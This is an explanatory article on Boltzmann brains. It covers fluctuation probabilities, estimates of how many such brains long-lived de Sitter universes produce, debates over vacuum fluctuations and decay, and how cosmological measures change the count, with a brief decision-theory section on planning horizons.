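# Boltzmann brains, cosmological measures and how far ahead an agent should plan

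## What Boltzmann brains are and what a planning horizon is

A Boltzmann brain is a hypothetical observer that forms when particles in an otherwise dead universe come together by chance as a working brain. It briefly has experiences, including memories of a life that never took place, and then falls apart. It is named after the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906), who suggested in the 1890s that the whole visible world might be a chance fluctuation.

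Physicists are interested in these brains because some otherwise respectable theories of the universe predict far too many of them. A universe that lasts long enough, and keeps fluctuating, eventually produces more of them than all the creatures that ever evolved on planets. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll warns that the standard model of cosmology may describe such a universe. If dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, space thins out and approaches de Sitter space, an empty and exponentially expanding spacetime. Like a sealed box of gas, de Sitter space has a fixed temperature, though a tiny one.

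Someone who believed such a theory would have to wonder whether she is a fluctuation, with perhaps only moments left. Whether she should still save for next year depends on her planning horizon, the furthest future time at which outcomes still affect what she chooses now.

### Entropy as a count

The argument rests on one formula from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of many particles. Take a box of gas. A microstate of the gas is a complete list of where every molecule is and how it is moving. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that look the same to someone who can measure only coarse features, such as the pressure in each corner. Boltzmann defined the entropy S of a macrostate as

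S = k log W,

where W is the number of microstates in it and k is a constant. In units where k equals 1, W is simply e to the power S.

Macrostates in which the gas fills the box evenly contain vastly more microstates than those in which it sits in a corner, so gas that starts in a corner spreads out. The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of a closed system never falls, is therefore overwhelmingly likely to hold but not certain. Thermal equilibrium is the macrostate with the most microstates. Gas that reaches it mostly stays there, but can briefly leave.

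How rare are such excursions? Andreas Albrecht and Sorbo, in *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004), assume, as is common, that a system spends roughly equal time in each of its microstates. The share of time it spends in a given macrostate is then the number of microstates in that macrostate divided by the total. If equilibrium has entropy S_max and the fluctuation has the lower entropy S_F, that share is e^(S_F) divided by e^(S_max). Writing ΔS for the drop in entropy, S_max − S_F, gives

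P(ΔS) ∝ exp(−ΔS).

If a box holds ten molecules, the chance that all ten are in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. The formula gives the same result, since the entropy drop is 10 × log 2, about 6.93, and exp(−6.93) is about 1/1,024. With 10^23 molecules, a modest amount of gas, the entropy drop is about 7 × 10^22, so nobody will ever see all of them in the left half.

The entropy in the formula is that of the whole system, including the parts that don't change. Albrecht and Sorbo illustrate this with a box of radiation at room temperature. They compare a fluctuation that squeezes the radiation from one cubic centimetre into a cubic millimetre in the corner with one that squeezes the radiation from two cubic centimetres into the same space. The first is more probable by a factor of about exp(5 × 10^8), because it leaves more of the box in equilibrium. In general,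 the most common fluctuation with a given feature is the one that disturbs the rest of the system least.

### From Boltzmann's world to a single brain

Boltzmann came to his suggestion while defending the statistical view of the second law. In 1890 Henri Poincaré had proved that a mechanical system confined to a bounded set of states eventually returns arbitrarily close to where it began. Ernst Zermelo objected that if every such system returns, entropy cannot always increase. One of Boltzmann's replies was that the universe, or at least our large part of it, started in a very improbable state and is still moving away from it. Most physicists now accept some version of this idea, called the Past Hypothesis.

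Boltzmann's other reply, which he credited to his old assistant Dr. Schuetz, did not require a special beginning. He suggested that the universe may be infinitely old and in equilibrium as a whole, with small regions that occasionally move far from equilibrium. We would live in one of those regions because nothing could live anywhere else. Boltzmann had published the idea in *Nature* on 28 February 1895, in a letter that *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology* quotes at length. He argued that no matter how improbable the state of our world is, some part of a large enough universe is likely to be in that state.

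Arthur Eddington found the flaw in Boltzmann's explanation in 1931. It requires only a fluctuation large enough to contain observers, and a galaxy full of stars is much larger than that. The probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with the drop in entropy, so a universe where a fluctuation produces mathematical physicists (Eddington's example) should at any given date be as disorganised as their existence permits. Our universe is far more organised than that. Carroll's earlier essay *What if Time Really Exists?* (2008) takes the argument to its limit, where a single mathematical physicist assembles suddenly out of the surrounding thermal radiation.

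Richard Feynman described a related test in his lectures to Caltech undergraduates in the early 1960s. If the order around us came from a fluctuation, we should find disorder every time we look at a part of the world we have never seen before. We keep finding order instead, so Feynman concluded that the order is left over from how things started, though he admitted that nobody understood why they started that way.

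People often object that a brain is more likely to evolve than to form by chance. Carroll answers that evolution works only in surroundings already very far from equilibrium, such as a planet lit by a hot star in a cold sky. We have such surroundings because the early universe had low entropy. Starting from equilibrium, a fluctuation would first have to produce the star and the planet, which is enormously less likely than producing the brain alone.

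Several writers took the argument as far as a lone brain. Jean Bricmont did so in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* (1996) and called the result a scientific version of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Albrecht and Sorbo brought the idea into modern cosmology in 2004. They wrote that "the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is simply your brain", complete with its "memories" of astronomical data. In *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* (2006), the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin credits them with the term and Martin Rees with the first discussion of disembodied brains, in 1997. Both the term and the idea seem slightly older. Bricmont's essay came out a year before Rees's book, and Albrecht and Sorbo themselves wrote that the paradox was "sometimes called" Boltzmann's Brain, citing a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler.

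Albrecht and Sorbo wanted to know whether cosmic inflation, a proposed burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, could get around the paradox. If one small fluctuation can start inflation, and inflation then produces a large universe with many brains in it, the improbability per brain may be much lower than for brains that form one at a time. Those brains would also have bodies and live on planets with others. The answer depends on how one calculates the probability of inflation starting, and the two methods that Albrecht and Sorbo compared gave opposite results.

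### Kinds of observer

An ordinary observer arises by normal processes, such as evolution, after a low-entropy Big Bang, so its memories mostly record real events. A fluctuation observer is any observer produced by a chance fluctuation out of equilibrium, whether or not the fluctuation also produces surroundings. A Boltzmann brain is the smallest kind of fluctuation observer, little more than a brain.

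*The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) defines a Boltzmann brain as one that forms when particles in equilibrium happen to fall into the macrostate the reader's brain is in now. This almost never happens, but in an eternal universe it will happen after an extremely long wait. The brain soon disintegrates, and equilibrium returns until another forms, probably somewhere else and from other particles.

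A Boltzmann brain can form slowly. Carroll points out that most fluctuations look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, so the brain usually comes together by the reverse of the process that will later take it apart. If a brain in empty space would freeze and then crumble over a long period, it takes just as long to form.

An ordinary photograph of a birthday party is evidence of a party because a chain of causes connects the two. If a photograph forms by random fluctuation, there is no reason for any party to have happened, because a fluctuation that also produced the party would require a much larger decrease in entropy. The same is true of a Boltzmann brain's memories.

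A Boltzmann brain need not be a lone human brain. The physicist Tom Banks notes in *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* that a bare human brain in empty space would immediately explode or die for lack of oxygen. A brain with a life-support system can also fluctuate into existence, though this is somewhat less likely. Banks also expects the smallest possible intelligent system to be far lighter and sturdier than a human brain, in which case "brain" is only a convenient word.

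Carroll goes further and describes Boltzmann Observers, who fluctuate into existence with arms and legs, an office and a telescope. Because a body, a desk and a room can fluctuate into existence along with a brain, seeing your hands on a desk doesn't rule out that you are a fluctuation. Neither does using a radio telescope to record what appears to be the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. The telescope only detects the radiation that reaches it. In a universe that fluctuates forever, such radiation arises by chance nearby far more often than a whole Big Bang fluctuates into existence and sends it.

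Don Page's *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) describes a brain that fluctuates into the same conscious state it would have if it had been observing a large region of the universe, although the region is nothing like what the brain takes it to be. Such a brain would seem to itself to have hands even if it had none. Carroll's larger observers still make the problem harder to dismiss, because with them the problem remains even if real observers need bodies and surroundings.

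### Credence, utility and the horizon

What someone should believe and do about all this calls for a few terms from probability and decision theory. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence someone gives a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. Bayes's theorem connects them:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D).

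Here P(T) is the prior for theory T, P(D | T) is the probability of the data D if T is true, and P(D) is the probability of D averaged over all the theories under consideration. For example, if 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy, a positive result should raise a patient's credence that they are ill from a prior of 1% to a posterior of about 9%.

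Self-locating credence is a degree of belief about which observer one is, or what time it is, within a given universe. For example, a passenger who wakes on a night train may know to the minute when it crosses the border but be unsure whether it has crossed yet, because they don't know the current time.

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent, the person or thing that chooses. If utility is money, buying a lottery ticket that costs 2 and pays 10 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so the ticket is worth buying.

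An agent that maximizes expected utility has a planning horizon if it might not survive. Suppose it has a one-in-two chance of surviving each day and can give up 1 unit of utility now for a later reward of 100 units, which it collects only if it is still alive. It should do so for a reward six days away, which has an expected value of 100/64, or about 1.6, but not for one seven days away, which has an expected value of 100/128, or about 0.8. Its horizon for rewards of that size is therefore six days. Making the reward a thousand times larger extends the horizon only to sixteen days, because the chance of survival halves each day.

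Getting from the physics of fluctuations to a choice takes four steps. The first is to count how many ordinary observers and how many fluctuation observers a theory contains. In an eternally inflating universe, where inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions like ours, both numbers are infinite, so physicists have to add a cosmological measure, a rule for assigning relative frequencies to events that each happen infinitely often.

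A belief rule then turns the frequencies into self-locating credences. The usual rule is typicality, the assumption that one should reason as if drawn at random from some class of observers, and the result depends heavily on the class. J. Richard Gott recounts in *Boltzmann Brains* (2008) that Page once favoured drawing at random from all conscious perceptions. Gott objected that he would then have to wonder why he was not an ant, since the Earth has about 10^15 of them, and he proposed counting only observers intelligent enough to ask whether they are Boltzmann brains. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki reject typicality as a fixed principle. They treat the probability of being each observer, which they call a xerographic distribution, as a separate assumption to state alongside the physical theory. Carroll's argument also applies at this step. He argues that theories predicting large numbers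 of fluctuation observers are cognitively unstable, meaning that believing them removes the grounds for believing them.

The last step is the decision, in which the agent combines its credences with its values and picks the act with the highest expected utility. A planning horizon appears only at this step. A theory in which almost every observer is a Boltzmann brain can therefore shorten an agent's plans only when combined with a measure, a belief rule and a set of values.

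## When a universe makes more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers

Whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers depends almost entirely on how long a universe lasts. Carroll shows this with two imaginary universes, each with a volume of about 10^78 cubic metres, comparable to that of our observable universe. He writes cubic centimetres, but this slip doesn't affect the result. Universe A lasts about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, while Universe B lasts about e^(10^122) seconds.

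If Earth were the only inhabited planet, the ordinary observers in each universe would be the 10^11 or so people who have ever lived. As an upper limit, Carroll allows 10^100 observers for each of a universe's roughly 10^24 stars, which leaves room for advanced civilizations that run conscious beings on computers. Ordinary observers appear only in the aftermath of the Big Bang, so the extra time in universe B adds none, and both universes have the same number, somewhere between 10^11 and 10^124.

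The number of Boltzmann brains is the rate at which they form multiplied by the volume and the lifetime. The rate is about e^(−ΔS). To estimate the entropy drop ΔS for a brain, Carroll treats the late universe as a thin gas of photons and gravitons, the particles of light and gravity. Its temperature T is about 10^−33 electronvolts, a unit that physicists use for energy, mass and temperature alike. The entropy of such a gas is roughly its number of particles, and each particle has an energy of about T. Making a brain of mass M therefore uses up about M/T particles, so

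ΔS ≈ M/T.

Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which is about a gram of matter, or 6 × 10^32 electronvolts. Dividing by 10^−33 gives a ΔS of about 10^66. The expected numbers of Boltzmann brains are then

universe A: 10^96 × e^(−10^66) ≈ 0,

universe B: e^(10^122) × e^(−10^66) ≈ e^(10^122).

In universe A, the volume times the lifetime is 10^96, or about e^221, and 221 is negligible next to 10^66, so ordinary observers easily outnumber Boltzmann brains. In universe B, subtracting 10^66 from 10^122 changes it by only one part in 10^56, so Boltzmann brains overwhelmingly outnumber ordinary observers.

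The result hardly depends on what counts as a brain. *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (Davenport and Olum, 2010) assumes a brain of one kilogram, which is suppressed by a factor of about e^(10^69). Universe B still produces about e^(10^122) of them. By Carroll's formula, B would be too short-lived to produce an observer only if the observer's mass were at least about 10^53 kilograms, comparable to all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. In universe A, even a single electron would be suppressed by a factor of about e^(5 × 10^38), so no reasonable definition of a brain would put one there. Boltzmann brains begin to outnumber ordinary observers at a lifetime of about e^(10^66), a number so large that it makes no difference whether the unit is seconds or billions of years.

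### Why our universe may be the long-lived kind

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to worry about this because they expected the universe either to collapse long before a brain could form or to expand until there was nothing left to make one from. In 1998, astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion is accelerating. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM (Λ cold dark matter), explains this with a cosmological constant, Λ, which is a fixed energy of empty space.

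In an accelerating universe, space expands so fast that light from objects beyond a certain distance can never reach us. This boundary, the cosmological horizon, is roughly 10^10 light-years away. In the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that the cosmological horizon gives off radiation, much as a black hole's horizon does. A particle detector left in otherwise empty de Sitter space would settle at about 10^−29 kelvin, the temperature in Carroll's calculation.

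Photons and gravitons interact too weakly to assemble into a brain. Carroll explains that rare collisions between unusually energetic ones can create matter in pairs, such as a proton and an antiproton. The two particles usually destroy each other quickly, but sometimes they fly apart. If de Sitter space really behaves like a hot gas, enough of these collisions will eventually happen close together to produce a brain.

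The horizon also has an entropy proportional to its area, about 10^122 for the measured amount of dark energy. In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002), Dyson, Kleban and Susskind assumed horizon complementarity, the idea that the region inside one observer's horizon is a complete and closed quantum system. The entropy then limits the whole system to about e^(10^122) independent states. Its quantum state behaves like a set of clock hands, one for each energy level, each turning at its own steady rate. Because the number of hands is finite, they all eventually come back close to where they started, which is the quantum version of Poincaré's recurrence theorem. Dyson and colleagues, who put the entropy at about 10^120, estimated that the universe would return to the conditions that start inflation about once every e^(10^120) units of time.

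Dyson and colleagues considered whole worlds rather than lone brains. The observable matter in today's universe has an entropy of about 10^100, so about e^(10^100) microstates look like our world. Only about e^(10^10) of those could have developed from inflation. In a universe that recurs forever, almost every world resembling ours would therefore have formed through a long series of very unlikely events. Livable worlds that look different from ours would be even more common. One of their examples has the same chemical elements as ours, but its background radiation is 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7. In a normal history, that much extra heat would have destroyed the fragile atomic nuclei early on. They suggested that perhaps the only reasonable conclusion is that our universe has no true cosmological constant.

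Horizon complementarity is still a conjecture. *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* finds that a finite entropy is incompatible with the full symmetry of de Sitter space, and speculates that such a space may always decay before it can recur. Even then, a universe could produce an enormous number of Boltzmann brains before it decayed, because they need only about e^(10^66) seconds to form, far less than the recurrence time.

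### Whether anything happens in a vacuum

The comparison with a box of gas may be mistaken. Molecules in a box keep moving even when the gas as a whole looks unchanged. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that de Sitter space can settle into a vacuum whose quantum state is stationary, so nothing in it moves or changes over time.

An electron in the lowest orbit of an atom is also in a stationary state. Physicists often call the spread in its position a quantum fluctuation, but the electron isn't jumping from place to place. Someone who repeatedly prepared the atom and measured the electron would get varying results only because each measurement changes the atom and leaves a record. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015), the same three physicists apply this reasoning to brains.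 A device that examined the vacuum would have a tiny chance of finding a brain, but an empty universe contains no such device.

They assume the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state is all there is and an event happens only when the state splits into separate branches. Splitting increases entropy, and the vacuum already has maximum entropy. Other versions of quantum theory need their own analysis. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* considers theories that add definite facts, such as particle positions, to the quantum state, and notes that each gives a clear answer about whether brains occur.

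If our universe is simply quantum fields in an expanding space, it should reach this vacuum. Any disturbance crosses the horizon within about ten billion years, far too soon for a brain to form, and never returns. If horizon complementarity is right, however, there is nothing beyond the horizon for a disturbance to escape to, so the horizon absorbs it and eventually sends it back. Boddy and colleagues accept that Boltzmann brains would then be a real problem. They think the problem could be avoided if our vacuum is temporary and the complete theory also allows a vacuum with zero energy, because the number of possible states is then infinite. Their argument therefore depends on whether that number is finite or infinite, which nobody can determine without a complete theory of quantum gravity.

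Seth Lloyd's *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem* (2016) challenges the claim that nothing happens in a stationary state. His approach assigns ordinary probabilities to sequences of events, called histories, as long as the alternatives don't interfere with one another. Boddy and colleagues illustrate it with a quantum pendulum in its lowest-energy state. A physicist who tracks the pendulum's energy finds a single history in which nothing changes, but one who tracks a set of states that turn into each other at regular intervals finds histories in which it swings. Both descriptions follow the approach's rules, though they can't be combined. Physicists can likewise describe the de Sitter vacuum so that brains form in it.

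Boddy and colleagues reply that if this were enough for a brain to exist, the number of observers would depend on how a physicist chose to describe the universe. Carroll adds that Lloyd's criterion would make brains inevitable in almost any cosmology, even in empty space at zero temperature. He and his co-authors would prefer to divide the world objectively into large-scale objects and their environment, and to count only events where the state truly branches. They admit they have not worked out how to do this or shown why it is the right method. Their claim that the vacuum contains no brains therefore rests partly on a conjecture about what counts as an event.

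Davenport and Olum considered whether brains could exist in a vacuum at zero temperature. The vacuum as a whole never changes, but the state of a small region, described on its own, is a combination of every possible arrangement of its contents, including a brain with exactly your present thoughts. Don Page calls such observers "brief brains" in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*. For a one-kilogram brain that lasts a tenth of a second, long enough for a thought, Davenport and Olum give a probability of about e^(−10^50). For a brain of the same mass that forms in de Sitter space and can last, the probability is about e^(−10^69). If vacuum brains count as observers, they are far more common than the lasting kind.

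One reason not to count vacuum brains is that they can't send a lasting signal or affect anything outside themselves. Gott makes a related argument about brains that form from the horizon's radiation. Observers who move differently have different horizons, so they see different radiation and different brains. Gott concludes that he could not be such a brain, though he might see one.

Davenport and Olum object that a person locked in a perfectly sealed box can't affect anything outside it either, yet we would still count that person as an observer. They also describe an experiment in which an electron can take two paths at once. On one path it sets off a computer that simulates a human mind and then runs backwards until no trace remains. Physicists would normally say that it makes no sense to ask whether the computation took place. Now suppose there are 1,000 of these set-ups and 10 ordinary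 computers that simulate minds, and you know that you are being simulated in one of the 1,010. If every set-up counts, the odds are 100 to 1 that you are in one of them. If half count, the odds are 50 to 1, and if none count, you must be in an ordinary computer. Whether the computations took place therefore has practical consequences. Davenport and Olum found neither including nor excluding vacuum brains entirely satisfactory.

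### Whether the vacuum decays in time

Even if brains can form in de Sitter space, the universe may not stay in that state long enough. Our vacuum may not have the lowest possible energy. If it doesn't, a tiny region can tunnel, or jump by a quantum process, to a lower-energy state. The region would then become a bubble that expands at nearly the speed of light, and nothing like us would survive inside it.

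A single bubble can't fill space, because the space outside it keeps expanding too. If bubbles form too rarely, most never meet, and the volume of old vacuum grows without limit. To fill space, about one bubble must form per horizon-sized volume in each period comparable to the present age of the universe. Gott reports that Page therefore proposed that the de Sitter phase ends in about 20 billion years, and that Page's version has "bubbles of nothing", which contain no space. Carroll calculates that even at the rate needed to fill space, the chance of a bubble reaching the Earth in a hundred years is only about 10^−8.

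*The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains* (Carroll, 2013) describes a proposal by Carroll and Kimberly Boddy for how known physics could make the vacuum decay this fast. The Higgs field, which gives many elementary particles their mass, may have a lower-energy state than its present one. Whether it does, and how quickly it would get there, depends mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark. If the top quark is light enough, our vacuum is stable. If it is somewhat heavier, bubbles of the lower-energy state form but never fill space. If it is heavier still, the bubbles should already have destroyed us. Decay safely prevents Boltzmann brains only at the boundary between the last two cases, where the top quark has a mass of about 178 GeV (billion electronvolts).

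The consensus measurement at the time was 173.20 ± 0.87 GeV, which differed from the required value by more than five times the uncertainty. A less precise measurement of 176.7 ± 3.6 GeV was compatible with that value, but Carroll expected the consensus figure to be close to correct. He also thought undiscovered particles or forces would probably affect the calculation. If none do, the known measurements favour a vacuum that decays too slowly to fill space with bubbles. Whether Boltzmann brains then outnumber ordinary observers depends on the cosmological measure, because the volume in which they must be counted is infinite.

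### Whether dark energy stays constant

Boltzmann brains would also stop forming from the horizon's heat if dark energy faded away, because the horizon and its temperature would disappear too. The main theoretical objection, which Carroll raises, is that a changing dark energy field requires tiny, finely tuned parameters.

In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has weakened over the last few billion years. The evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery in physics, and Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, still describe an unchanging cosmological constant as "plausible but not certain". Even a firm detection of weakening would not show that the universe avoids making more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers, since dark energy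 could weaken for a while and then level off above zero. But a decline far too slow for any telescope to detect would be enough to avoid that outcome, provided it finished well before e^(10^66) years.

Davenport and Olum point out that a universe with fading dark energy avoids the problem only if vacuum brains don't count. If dark energy disappears, the universe ends as endless, empty, flat space. Conservation of energy prevents lasting brains from forming there, but there are still infinitely many vacuum brains. Unlike de Sitter space, flat space can't produce new inflating regions with ordinary observers of their own.

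Dark energy might also give way to a new cycle of the universe. Gott mentions a model by Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok in which the present phase lasts perhaps a trillion years before the universe reheats and starts again. That is far too short a time for Boltzmann brains to be a concern.

### A limit on the length of a cosmic cycle

A universe with a finite number of states can also be cyclic without any change in its laws. Dyson and colleagues noted that such a universe might avoid the usual large number of small fluctuations if it never visited most of its available states, though they thought this very unlikely. The 2026 model by Carroll and colleagues works this way.

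In the picture of clock hands, suppose that every hand turns at a whole-number multiple of one slow basic rate. By the time a hand at the basic rate would have gone round once, every other hand has completed a whole number of turns, and the universe is back exactly where it began. If ω is the basic energy step, then in suitable units the period is

T = 2π/ω.

The period doesn't depend directly on the number of states, so it can be vastly shorter than the recurrence time. If the universe starts with very low entropy, it returns to that condition once per cycle. We would see this low-entropy state as the Big Bang. Observers on the other side of it would also place it in their past, because entropy increases in both directions away from it.

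Carroll and colleagues simulated a system with 111 independent states, divided into macrostates of 1, 10 and 100. They set each energy level to ω times a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, and started the system in the smallest macrostate. Entropy rose quickly and stayed near its maximum with small dips, then fell back to its starting value at the end of each period. Under the usual formula for fluctuations, drops this large would be far rarer.

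For ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains, the cycle has to end before too many brains form. The number of brains per cycle is about e^(−10^66) multiplied by the period and the volume. Requiring this to be smaller than the number of ordinary observers gives an upper limit on the period of about e^(10^66), the same threshold that separates universe A from universe B. For a lower limit, the authors suppose that ω is no larger than the energy of a single photon with a wavelength as long as the distance to the horizon. The allowed range is then

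10^10 years ≤ T ≤ e^(10^66).

The upper limit rules out the obvious guess that ω is some ordinary energy divided by the total number of states. That guess would make the period about e^(10^122), and Boltzmann brains would dominate. Carroll and colleagues think a larger ω is entirely reasonable, because the guessed value is absurdly small by the standards of known physics and many states can share the same energy. The limit could also be looser if a real observer requires a larger fluctuation than they assume.

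The model still depends on the assumptions that the energy levels line up and that the universe starts with very low entropy. The authors write that they "have no idea" why either should be true. They also have no complete account of how space and time would emerge from the quantum state, so they have shown only that a universe with finitely many states need not be full of Boltzmann brains.

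## How the choice of cosmological measure changes the count

Carroll's universes A and B each had a fixed volume and lifetime, so he could count everything in them. In most models of inflation, the volume and lifetime are both infinite.

Inflation takes place in a high-energy vacuum. A vacuum here is a state of empty space with its own energy and perhaps its own laws of physics. The high-energy vacuum expands exponentially but decays by forming bubbles of lower energy, as our own vacuum might. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) compares this bubble formation to boiling water. Inside a bubble, inflation eventually ends and its energy turns into hot matter. Observers who evolve there would call that moment the Big Bang.

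The space between the bubbles keeps inflating. If its volume would grow twentyfold in the time bubbles take to fill half of it, the inflating volume still grows tenfold, and tenfold again in the next period of the same length. Inflation ends wherever a bubble forms but never ends everywhere, so physicists call it eternal. It produces an endless supply of bubbles, also called pocket universes. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, point out that the space inside each bubble is also infinite, so a single bubble contains either no observers or infinitely many.

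String theory, a candidate for unifying gravity and quantum mechanics, may allow some 10^500 vacua, and eternal inflation could produce bubbles of all of them. Schellekens (2013), in *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory*, writes that this picture depends on three large conditions: inflation must go on forever, it must reach every vacuum, and ours must be one of them.

When two groups are infinite, the ratio between them depends on the order of counting. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., half of the numbers are odd. The list can be reordered to have two odd numbers for every even one: 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, .... Every whole number still appears exactly once, but about two thirds of any long stretch from the start are odd. A cosmological measure similarly puts observers in an order. Most measures count the observers within a cutoff and find the value the ratio approaches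 as the cutoff moves outward.

### Proper time and the youngness paradox

The simplest cutoff uses ordinary clocks, scattered over a small patch of inflating space, that start at zero and fall freely. The proper-time measure counts everything that happens before the clocks read t, then lets t grow without limit. Physicists also call it the standard volume-weighted measure, because a region counts for more as its volume grows. The older comoving measure ignores this growth.

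With a proper-time cutoff, Boltzmann brains in old, empty bubbles do not outnumber ordinary observers. The fastest-expanding vacuum determines the growth rate of the whole multiverse, and the number of new bubbles rises exponentially at that rate. At any given time, almost all bubbles are therefore young.

Unfortunately, the same effect makes it extremely unlikely that we would live in a bubble as old as ours, a problem called the youngness paradox. Bousso and colleagues compare bubbles that are 13.7 billion years old, about the age of our universe, with bubbles that are 13 billion years old. The younger ones had an extra 0.7 billion years to form. If the fastest vacuum doubles in size in under 10^−43 seconds, as physicists expect in string theory, the number of new bubbles grows by a factor of about e^(10^60) in that time, so there are about that many younger bubbles for every one as old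 as ours. Each younger bubble may contain fewer observers, but not few enough to offset this factor. Even an age difference of one minute gives younger bubbles an overwhelming majority.

The proper-time cutoff favors early observers so strongly that the most common ones are chance fluctuations in the hot, dense early universe rather than evolved beings. Bousso and colleagues call them "Boltzmann babies". The cutoff thus replaces one kind of fluctuation observer with another. If it were correct, we would also almost certainly measure a background radiation hotter than the 2.7 degrees above absolute zero that we find.

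The measure even makes wrong predictions about laboratory experiments. Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki (2008), in *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse*, apply it to an experiment that times the decay of an unstable particle. Observers who see an early decay finish sooner, so more of them fall before the cutoff. The growth factor is so large that it outweighs the physics of the particle, and the measure predicts that every unstable particle should decay almost immediately.

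### Counting one bubble at a time

In 2006 Andrei Linde used a proper-time cutoff to show that Boltzmann brains need not dominate an eternally inflating universe. Page replied in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains* that the result depends on the cutoff. He imagined people who are clear-headed for 100 years and then senile for trillions, so each has more confused observations than clear ones over a lifetime. If the population grows fast enough, the young always outnumber the old, so most observations at any one time are clear.

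Suppose each person has one clear observation in youth and ten confused ones in old age, and each generation is 100 times larger than the one before. For every 100 young people having one clear observation each, there is only one old person having ten confused ones. Clear observations therefore outnumber confused ones by 10 to 1 at any given time, but counting over each person's whole life reverses the ratio.

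Page then counted the second way, taking one connected region of our kind of vacuum, from its formation to its decay, and including every observer in it. If the region began in a finite space, it has a finite number of ordinary observers. But if the vacuum's half-life is more than about 20 billion years, the region expands faster than it decays, and the expected number of Boltzmann brains is infinite. This is still a form of volume weighting, and Page thought it at least as natural as Linde's. He wanted to show that Linde's cutoff was one of several options and that nothing yet singled it out. He did not recommend his own count, because our orderly observations are strong evidence against it.

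Pocket-based measures generalize this way of counting. They assign a probability to each kind of pocket and then to each observer within a pocket, for example by counting inside a very large sphere. Because these measures include a pocket's entire future, Boltzmann brains tend to outnumber ordinary observers in the count. Bousso and colleagues report that one such proposal originally gave a probability of 1 for being a Boltzmann brain, and they considered the later fix ad hoc.

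### The scale-factor cutoff

The scale-factor cutoff replaces seconds with a measure of expansion. If the space around a clock has stretched by a factor a, the clock reads

t = log a.

*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) describes the scale-factor cutoff using imaginary dust spread evenly over the starting patch. The dust thins out as space expands, and counting stops wherever its density drops below a chosen level.

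In one unit of scale-factor time, volume grows by a factor of e^3, or about 20, in every vacuum. A fast-expanding vacuum goes through more units per second, but when volumes are compared at equal scale-factor times, its faster expansion gives it no advantage. The factor of e^(10^60) behind the youngness paradox therefore disappears.

De Simone and colleagues use toy models to work out what happens to Boltzmann brains. The main part of one of them is a chain of four vacua:

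D ⇄ F → I → B.

Ordinary observers exist only in vacuum I, which forms when F, a high-energy vacuum, decays. Vacuum I then decays into B, where everything soon ends. D is a very long-lived vacuum that holds most of the volume. It occasionally jumps up to F, which keeps F from running out.

Let f_F and f_I be the shares of the total volume that F and I occupy. Let κ_F be the rate at which F turns into I, κ_I the rate at which I decays, and κ_BB the rate at which Boltzmann brains form in I, all per horizon-sized volume and per unit of scale-factor time. Expansion multiplies every volume equally, so the shares change only when one vacuum turns into another:

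rate of change of f_I = κ_F f_F − κ_I f_I.

After a long time the shares settle into nearly fixed proportions. Gains and losses must then balance, so

κ_F f_F = κ_I f_I.

Ordinary observers appear only in the aftermath of a Big Bang, which means in newly formed regions of I. Their number is proportional to κ_F f_F. Boltzmann brains form everywhere in I for as long as it lasts, so their number is proportional to κ_BB f_I. Dividing one by the other and using the balance gives

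Boltzmann brains / ordinary observers ≈ κ_BB f_I / κ_F f_F = κ_BB / κ_I.

For example, ignoring expansion, suppose that vacuum I fills a million units of volume. If one unit in 1,000 decays in each period, 1,000 new units must form to replace the losses. If each new unit produces one ordinary observer, and one unit in 100,000 produces a Boltzmann brain, each period adds 1,000 ordinary observers and 10 brains. Ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains only if the vacuum decays faster than it produces brains.

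This condition is much easier to satisfy than Page's requirement that the vacuum decay within about 20 billion years. By Carroll's estimate of how rarely Boltzmann brains form, our vacuum could last up to about e^(10^66) years and still meet the condition.

The derivation leaves out the number of ordinary observers a new region produces. This is safe because the estimated rates for Boltzmann brains lie between e^(−10^120) and e^(−10^16), which are so small that De Simone and colleagues treat any factor between e^(−10^14) and e^(10^14) as 1. The result of the comparison is the same even if life arises only once in 10^1000 regions the size of our observable universe.

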